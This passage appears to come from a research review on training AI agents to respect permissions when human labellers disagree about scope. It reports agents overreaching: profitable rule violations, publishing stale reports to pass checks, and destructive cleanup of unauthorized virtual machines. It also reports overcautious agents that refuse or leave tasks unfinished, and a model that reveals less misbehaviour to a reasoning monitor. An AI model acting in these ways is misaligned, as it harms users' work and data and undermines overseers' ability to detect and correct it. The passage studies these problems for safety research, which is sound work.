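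Keeping all the ratings reduced the chatbots' toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, which fits the calculation that majority vote ignores objections from a minority. Dataset size is another possible explanation, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for only 1,761 answers, and combining them leaves far fewer examples. The unanimous set would have been smaller still, at roughly 15% of the answers. In a separate comparison, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, so the training method may matter more than the rule for combining votes.

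However, keeping every vote does not by itself protect a minority. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO training on data that mixed majority and minority preferences. The model increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers. On the minority's examples, it scored the rejected answer above the chosen one, and the gap widened as training went on. An agent trained this way on conflicting scope labels would probably adopt the more common view of each type of action.

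### Leaving the choice until the agent runs

A developer can also keep the disagreement out of training and use it when the model runs. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have a model write several answers and pick one with a formula that ranks answers in the same order as Dorka's:

value = −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−β × reward))

For the shared invoice edit with two flags out of five, whose average gain is −0.1, the formula gives −0.22 with β = 1 and −0.52 with β = 5. A larger β gives the objectors more weight. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement about the chosen answers and similar average quality. Because the model does not change, a developer could use a high β for payments and a low one for comments. The candidates would still need to include a reasonable attempt at the task, or the formula would pick the question or refusal that nobody minds.

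Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models so that the share of models preferring each answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it, and then training a separate chatbot on each one. They suggest showing the user answers from all the chatbots, letting the user choose one, or picking one at random for each request. Their method does not require knowing which annotator gave which vote.

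For an agent, the second option is the most promising, since a user could choose a strict version that leaves files alone or a lenient one that tidies them while it works. Random choice would be a poor way to decide scope, because if 60% of labellers accept the shared edit, the agent would make it in about 60% of sessions, and a user who objects could not predict which ones.

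## Studies of judge panels and expert adjudication

A developer who wants one label for a contested run can collect more votes or ask an expert to decide. For *ScopeBench*, five people labelled 100 agent runs and agreed unanimously on 68, of which 57 were violations and 11 were within scope. The labels for the other 32 depend on how the votes are combined. Majority vote gives 74 violations overall, while counting any single flag gives 89. The benchmark's model judge flagged nine runs that the majority had passed, eight of which had one or two human flags. In a second sample, an expert upheld 36 of the judge's 50 flags and found no violation that the judge had missed. An agent trained on this judge's verdicts would therefore face a stricter standard than the majority's.

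### When extra votes help

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority voting improves accuracy if each voter is right more often than wrong and voters make their mistakes independently. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. The tired testers in Anthropic's study did not meet the first condition, since they let most dangerous commands through, and model judges tend not to meet the second because their mistakes are correlated.

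Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if φ is 0 and one if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

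The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; with independent errors, the expected number is less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli treats the human majority label as correct. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Mixing models from different companies helped little, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. A different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of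 a "decision model" from another vendor.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel's vote shares matched the spread of answers from 100 people about as well as the answers of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. For labels of toxic comments, where people probably disagree over how bad a comment must be to qualify, a different panel of 32 was worth about 1.5 people. Nobody has repeated the test on scope labels, but a developer who uses a panel's vote share as a soft label may learn little about how many users would object.

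Li and colleagues started with a panel of the five or seven most accurate judge models and replaced up to two strong but redundant ones with weaker models that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same items, so the improvement on new items could be smaller.

### Weighting judges by reliability

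Majority voting gives every judge the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each judge's reliability without the correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, often the majority's, and estimates how often each judge correctly flags violations and wrongly flags permitted actions. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

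Suppose violations and permitted runs are equally common, and the method estimates that judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C are each right 60% of the time. A flags a run, and B and C pass it. A's flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The final odds are 4 to 1, so the run has an 80% chance of being a violation, even though two of the three judges passed it.

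The method fails when most judges share a blind spot. Suppose four judges label 100 runs, and in 20 of them the agent edited documentation without permission. Three judges treat such edits as acceptable and pass all 100 runs, while the fourth flags those 20. Because the method starts from the majority label, it treats every run as permitted. It then estimates that the first three judges make no mistakes and that the fourth wrongly flags 20% of permitted runs. The only judge that was right gets the least weight, and the agent learns that it may edit documentation without permission. If three judges shared an overly strict reading instead, the agent would learn to be too cautious.

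The method assumes that the judges err independently given the true label. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, below the 72.0% of plain majority voting, though it did slightly better than majority voting on another dataset. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, reached only 72.2%. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, found similar dependence among three language models that classified the stated purposes of grants to US universities. In a sample, all three differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the texts, compared with 0.2% if their errors had been independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method, but somebody still has to decide the right labels for those examples.

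### Who adjudicates, and which cases

An adjudication procedure has to specify who decides, which cases they see and what written rule they apply. The user is the natural judge of scope but is rarely available during training, so a benchmark owner, a domain expert or a group of raters usually decides instead.

In Koomullil's study, three people independently read 651 grant descriptions and disagreed on 152 about whether the purpose was research. They then settled those cases together, with their first answers in view. The joint decision overturned the original majority in 53 of the 152 cases (35%). In 46 of those 53, the label changed to "research", so the final labels were closest to those of the reader who had used "research" most. If a panel judging scope drifted the same way towards "overreach", adjudication would be much stricter than the majority vote it replaced.

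Overturns can also be rare. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert reviewed 400 product labels on which a panel of models agreed with the original labelling system, and overturned 12. All 12 were cases where the panel had split, and they made up 4% of those cases. The low rate may be because product attributes are usually facts that a reviewer can look up. Judging whether a user would mind an edit is probably closer to the grant example.

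Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical experts and professional fact-checkers review sections of chatbot answers to health questions. Two experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people settled conflicts over factual errors in summaries and agreed on 83% to 88% of them.

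Sending only split votes to an adjudicator leaves the annotators' shared mistakes uncorrected. Cecil and Freedman therefore also sent 389 sections that only a model judge had flagged. The model's flags had a precision of 2% when measured against the labels on which the first annotators all agreed, and 90% after medical experts adjudicated the conflicts. The second figure is probably too high, because the experts read the model's comments before giving their final answers, and its flags helped determine which sections they saw.

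To check judgments of scope, a developer could send adjudicators a sample of the runs that every judge passed. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a more selective version for factual claims, which sends a unanimously approved claim to an evidence check when it resembles false claims the judges are known to have missed together.

### Rewriting the rule

An adjudicator can settle a single case or revise the rule to cover similar ones. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes annotators who revised the rule. They were labelling runs from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and their guideline was unclear about customers who end the conversation early. At the adjudication session, they added that an agent must still carry out a change the customer has fully confirmed. They applied this to all seven runs it covered and wrote a justification for each. The new rule penalizes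 timidity, since an agent now fails the task if it doesn't make a confirmed change because the customer has left.

Clearer rules can greatly reduce disagreement among people. In a text-classification experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a codebook with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases raised agreement among three people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with people, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) includes a similar test on 75 items about legal duties such as disclosure. At first, the most common human answer differed from a model's label on 18 items, often because people thought a regulation did not apply. After the researchers supplied the conditions that trigger each duty, most annotators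 still disagreed with the model on nine items.

Models can also rewrite rules, but agreement among judges is weak evidence that the new rule is right. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge to apply a rule under 12 styles of legal interpretation, and trained or prompted another model to reword the rule so that the verdicts would agree. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match. Across five rules, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

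One rewrite changed "must discourage and oppose torture" to "must not promote or condone torture". A response that never mentions torture arguably breaks the original rule but clearly obeys the rewrite. Most people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but such a change could matter a lot in an agent's instructions. For example, changing "ask before editing shared files" to "do not edit shared files" would make the rule easier to apply consistently, but it would also stop the agent from doing work that the user would have approved.

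Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting a rubric to make model judges agree more also makes them agree more with human experts. They found the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither measure clearly improved. A developer who rewrites a scope rubric this way could end up with judges that apply the wrong threshold more consistently.

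### What adjudication costs

Relabelling with models is cheap. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judge requests. People's time costs far more, and published studies, such as Koomullil's, often don't report that cost. By a rough count, three people each reading 651 texts do 1,953 readings. If all three reread 152 of those texts, that adds 456 readings, or 23%, not counting discussion time.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tried to save human effort by choosing which cases people see. GPT-4o labelled every pair of answers in a dataset, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They kept the labels the reward model agreed with most, reversed those it contradicted most strongly, and had people label a batch of less extreme conflicts. They then trained the next reward model on the kept labels and the human ones, repeating each human label to give it more influence,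 and began the cycle again.

On a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. Without any human labels, five rounds of the same process left accuracy at about 75%. A chatbot trained on the final labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, and 55.7% when people labelled every pair.

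Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues treated the datasets' human labels as correct, so their results do not show whether the process can handle real disagreement among users. The process could also miss a consistent error by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o approved every documentation edit, the reward model would learn to approve them too, and no person would review those edits. The final reward model also relabels the whole dataset, so a few people's interpretation of the rule can spread to every similar case.

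### One threshold for every case

That spread is the main objection to adjudication. A three-to-two split among five raters shows that some people would mind. Once an adjudicator accepts the shared invoice edit, every such edit earns its full task reward and the objectors have no influence. As in the earlier calculation for majority vote, the agent would then make the edit in most runs, whereas it would almost never do so if the adjudicator had ruled against it. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many runs, but an adjudicator's mistaken threshold pushes the agent the same way every time.

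An adjudicator's reading may also be no more correct than the readings it overrules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three model judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, all six identified the missing citation, but the marking rules did not cover such an answer. One examiner read the rules strictly every time, the other two read them generously, and the models took a middle position. All of these readings were consistent with the rules. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model picks one reading of an ambiguous term, its answer can be mistaken for fact and hide the alternatives.

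The best reply is that majority voting also imposes a threshold, but an unwritten one that nobody can inspect or change. Anyone who thinks Lim and Neo's rubric is too strict about comments can find the relevant sentence and rewrite it.

The reply works only if the procedure leaves a usable record. Koomullil's readers gave no reasons and left their codebook unchanged, so an outsider can't tell what threshold they applied to the split cases. The tau2-bench annotators published their guideline, their original labels and their justifications. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, also records final decisions separately from individual annotators' answers, so a developer can find the cases where a ruling overrode a large minority.

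Changing the rule also requires reviewing old labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts labelling tutoring sessions postponed unresolved cases until their codebook gave clearer guidance, but they did not update finished labels when the codebook later changed. If a developer also left old scope labels unchanged, part of the reward would still be based on the abandoned threshold.

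A written rule can set different thresholds for different actions, or require the agent to ask. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find the clauses that need such treatment. They collect people's verdicts on how a rule applies to a set of cases and score each case as 4x(1 − x), where x is the average verdict. A unanimous case scores 0, and one that splits three to two scores 0.96. They also point out that ambiguity can be useful because it lets a rule adapt to circumstances its writers did not foresee. An agent could treat a high-scoring clause as an instruction to ask the user until someone has a good reason to settle the ambiguity.

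## Experiments that train agents to respect permissions

A few researchers have trained tool-using agents with rewards that depend on whether the agents stay within their permissions. Programs generated the labels, so nobody disagreed about them. These experiments show how a penalty changes an agent, but they provide only limited evidence about how to handle cases where people disagree on the label.

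### A penalty on violations that pay

Shen built tasks that an agent could finish within the rules but that gave a higher reward if it broke them. In one workflow, the agent has a fixed allowance of outside calls. The tools accept extra calls, which get more computing jobs done, but the instructions forbid them. In another, the agent repairs software and publishes proof that it passes certain checks, but can cheat by publishing an old report. Shen calls a violation profitable if it earns a higher reward than any run that follows the rules could.

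Shen trained two agents from the same model, one on task reward alone and the other with a violation penalty of 1. Shen then tested both agents and the original model on 24 outside-service tasks, each with a restricted allowance and an expanded one. Each agent made 48 attempts per allowance.

| Measure | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: broke the allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
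| Restricted: finished with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted: work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Expanded: lawfully used the extra calls | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Expanded: work done (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Expanded: finished all the work | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

Training on task reward alone made the agent more capable and more permissive. The agent trained with the penalty exceeded its allowance less often than the original model and completed slightly more work.

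The expanded allowance tests whether the penalty-trained agent simply learned to make few calls, since such an agent would leave the extra ones unused. The agent did use them. In one pair of runs, it made 9 calls under the restricted allowance and 17 under the expanded one, which let it finish all the work. It finished all the work in 43 of 48 attempts, compared with 47 for the agent trained on task reward alone. On another 24 tasks, that gap almost disappeared, and both agents used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts.

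This test covers only one kind of timidity. The instructions always stated the allowance, so the agent had little reason to ask about it, and Shen did not measure needless questions. Shen also compared one trained agent per condition, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

The effect partly carried over to unfamiliar work. Shen took agents trained on resource limits and tested them on 32 software-release tasks in which the owner changed the checking rules and the terms of approval partway through. All the agents did the required work every time. The penalty-trained agent avoided violations in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone and 67.2% for the original model. Compared with the original model, the penalty-trained agent gained about 22 points and the other agent lost about 14. When Shen combined these changes with a permission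 that the owner revoked and later restored in a different form, the penalty-trained agent broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts.

### Missed and dropped labels

Shen trained agents on task reward alone, leaving profitable violations unlabelled, and varied the share of training tasks that contained a conflict, where the most profitable route was forbidden. After equal amounts of training, the agent committed profitable violations on 18.8% of restricted outside-service attempts when 25% of its tasks had conflicts, and on 81.3% when all of them did. With longer training, the agent with 25% conflicts reached 97.9% after 128 updates. That run used 256 tasks, so only about 64 contained a conflict.

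If a developer deletes the labels on contested cases but keeps the task reward, those cases give the agent the same incentive as Shen's training without a penalty. The agent would probably learn to overreach wherever doing so increased its reward, even if contested cases were a minority. This is an inference, since Shen did not delete any labels, and a developer's remaining labels would still penalize clear violations. Task reward alone would not teach many contested actions, such as the comment edit, because they earn nothing extra.

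Random misses should do less damage than consistent ones, because they only shrink the average penalty. Even half of Shen's penalty would exceed the reward of roughly 0.3 that a violation seems to have earned in the restricted tasks. But if the labeller always misses one kind of violation, such as unrequested documentation edits, the penalty for that kind is zero however large λ is.

Deleting whole runs is closer to another of Shen's experiments, which trained agents only on software repair and then tested them on dividing up a limited budget. The penalty-trained agent overspent in 39 of 62 attempts, the same as the original model, while the agent trained on task reward alone overspent in 46. Penalizing violations in software repair kept overspending from rising but did not reduce it. By analogy, an agent that never trains on contested cases might roughly keep its original behavior on them.

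Some developers may wait to label contested cases until the rules are clearer. Shen's results suggest that if the agent keeps training on task reward in the meantime, it could learn violations that are hard to train out later. Shen took an agent that had already learned to break the rules and continued its training with the penalty. On outside-service tasks, it still broke the allowance in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for an agent that continued without the penalty. On budget tasks, the two agents broke it in 31 and 43 attempts. Longer training with the penalty might have reduced violations further.

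### Graded penalties

Shen's penalty is the same for every violation. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained the same base model with a penalty that grows with the amount of excess authority. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a broad area and leaving lasting changes. Each task comes with the level it needs on each dimension, and the penalty counts only the amount above that level. If the user asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the task needs no writing, so any edit is excess.

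Under Tu and Tu's reward, a run earns 0.60 for completing the task, 0.20 for gathering enough evidence and 0.10 for correctly handing a problem to a person. It loses 0.20 times its penalty score for excess authority, plus further amounts for faults such as attempting a blocked action. Ignoring the handoff bonus and other faults, an agent that completes the task with enough evidence and a penalty score of 1 earns 0.60, still more than it would earn by doing nothing. Shen's deduction would leave a successful but violating run with nothing if its task reward was 1. Tu and Tu's reward is therefore less likely to teach inaction, but it can still favour overreach when the agent knows no other way to finish. They also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so small penalties stay small.

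On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Together, these figures imply that overall task success rose from about 69% to 99%, so most of the gain came from the agent completing more tasks. Since it completed nearly every task, it can't often have stopped or handed over work needlessly.

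Tu and Tu trained the model three times and reported full results for the best version. On a subset of 206 tasks, that version scored 97.6% and the others about 86%. They chose it using tasks that also counted towards the final 500, so the headline result is probably somewhat too high.

The training also transferred poorly to a separate benchmark, ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when an ordinary one would do. The original model chose the more powerful tool in 45.2% of scenarios, and the trained model did so in 45.0%. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, the rate fell to 38.1%, and the agent completed more of the benchmark's tasks. Agents may therefore need practice on each kind of contested action.

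Tu and Tu's penalty includes a term for confidence in the label, which is the closest thing to a soft label in these agent experiments. They did not test the term's effect separately.

For a direct comparison of graded and yes-or-no rewards, the best evidence concerns a different meaning of "scope". Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, use the word for the part of a text that an instruction governs, such as every paragraph or the last sentence. It has nothing to do with permission. They trained two language models to follow several such instructions at once, using three versions of the reward:

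| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing for the whole response | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Yes or no for each instruction | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Graded by how badly each instruction was broken | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The scores are percentages averaged over several tests. Under the graded reward, a near miss earns partial credit that shrinks quickly as the error grows. Wen and colleagues limit this credit so that fully obeying one more instruction always earns more than any combination of near misses. Without the limit, the averages fell to 51.6 and 53.5.

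Graded rewards help partly because they less often give every attempt in a group the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from such ties. They could help agents in the same way, since a yes-or-no label treats reading one unnecessary file the same as exporting a whole database. But an error in word count can be measured, whereas somebody must decide how serious an overreach is. As with soft labels, a small penalty may also be less than the gain from overreaching.

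### Restraint without finished work

An agent can also avoid overreach by failing to complete its task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each of which could be completed within bounds but also offered a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs but could also search a manager's mailbox. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed the task in only 26.9%. The models that completed more than 90% of their tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of runs.

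Cao and colleagues then ran four of the models in software that makes a model write a plan before carrying it out. Overreach by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. By these figures, the share of all runs that finished the task without overreaching fell from 37% to about 21%. Two other models showed the same pattern, while the smallest overreached more often and completed less.

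A developer who tracked only violations in this experiment would wrongly conclude that the planning software had worked. The experiment changed the software around the models and did not train them, but training could produce the same misleading result. A person also checked 20 of the benchmark's tasks and found that only 70% had a workable way to finish within bounds, so some of the measured overreach may have been unavoidable.

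Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones too, a problem researchers have long faced. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, the model earned a reward for a helpful answer. On harmful prompts, it earned one reward for a safe final answer and another, up to a limit, for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning. The idea is that a model that has thought through what a request could mean will refuse more selectively.

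The two rewards worked only when each applied to its own part of the text. When Kim and Kumar applied their sum to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Separate rewards scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for rewarding only safe answers on harmful prompts.

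The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which detects timidity poorly. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety and 0 for willingness, giving it a combined score of 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 for a model that scored 0.7 on both. The ranking of the three versions may be right, but the figures don't show how many needless refusals the method prevented.

The mixture of prompts is probably the most useful part for agents. A developer could pair tasks that forbid an action with otherwise identical tasks that allow it, and reward finished work in both, so that the agent could not do well by always holding back. Shen uses paired allowances this way as a test, and they could also serve as training data.

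### OpenAI's reports on its own models

AI companies train on far more varied work, but they publish less about how they do it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to avoid overwriting users' data while working more independently, whereas earlier models had relied on extra instructions to be careful. In a test where the workspace contained other people's changes, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, left them intact in 83% of runs, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model completed the task without overwriting anything in 44% of runs.

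In OpenAI's simulations of its own staff's coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. In one case, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. It also says that overreach in coding often comes from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. A reward that does not penalize unlabelled actions could encourage the same assumption, though OpenAI does not say that this was the cause.

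OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation before actions such as payments, and outside developers can supply their own policy. This resembles adjudication, except that a developer can change the rule without retraining the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on tests of confirmation, close to the scores of earlier models. OpenAI also defines needless confirmation-seeking, but uses the definition to test whether a monitor can detect it from the model's reasoning, and does not report how often it happens.

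OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to overreach less. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes this to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of reinforcement learning. Across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with very difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

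The drop in flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If Astra's monitor works similarly, it could miss more violations. The simulation also counts only serious misbehaviour, so it provides little evidence about minor edits that labellers disagree on.

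OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result covers requests that might look dangerous, such as questions about security, and does not show whether Astra asks permission for work that a user has already approved.
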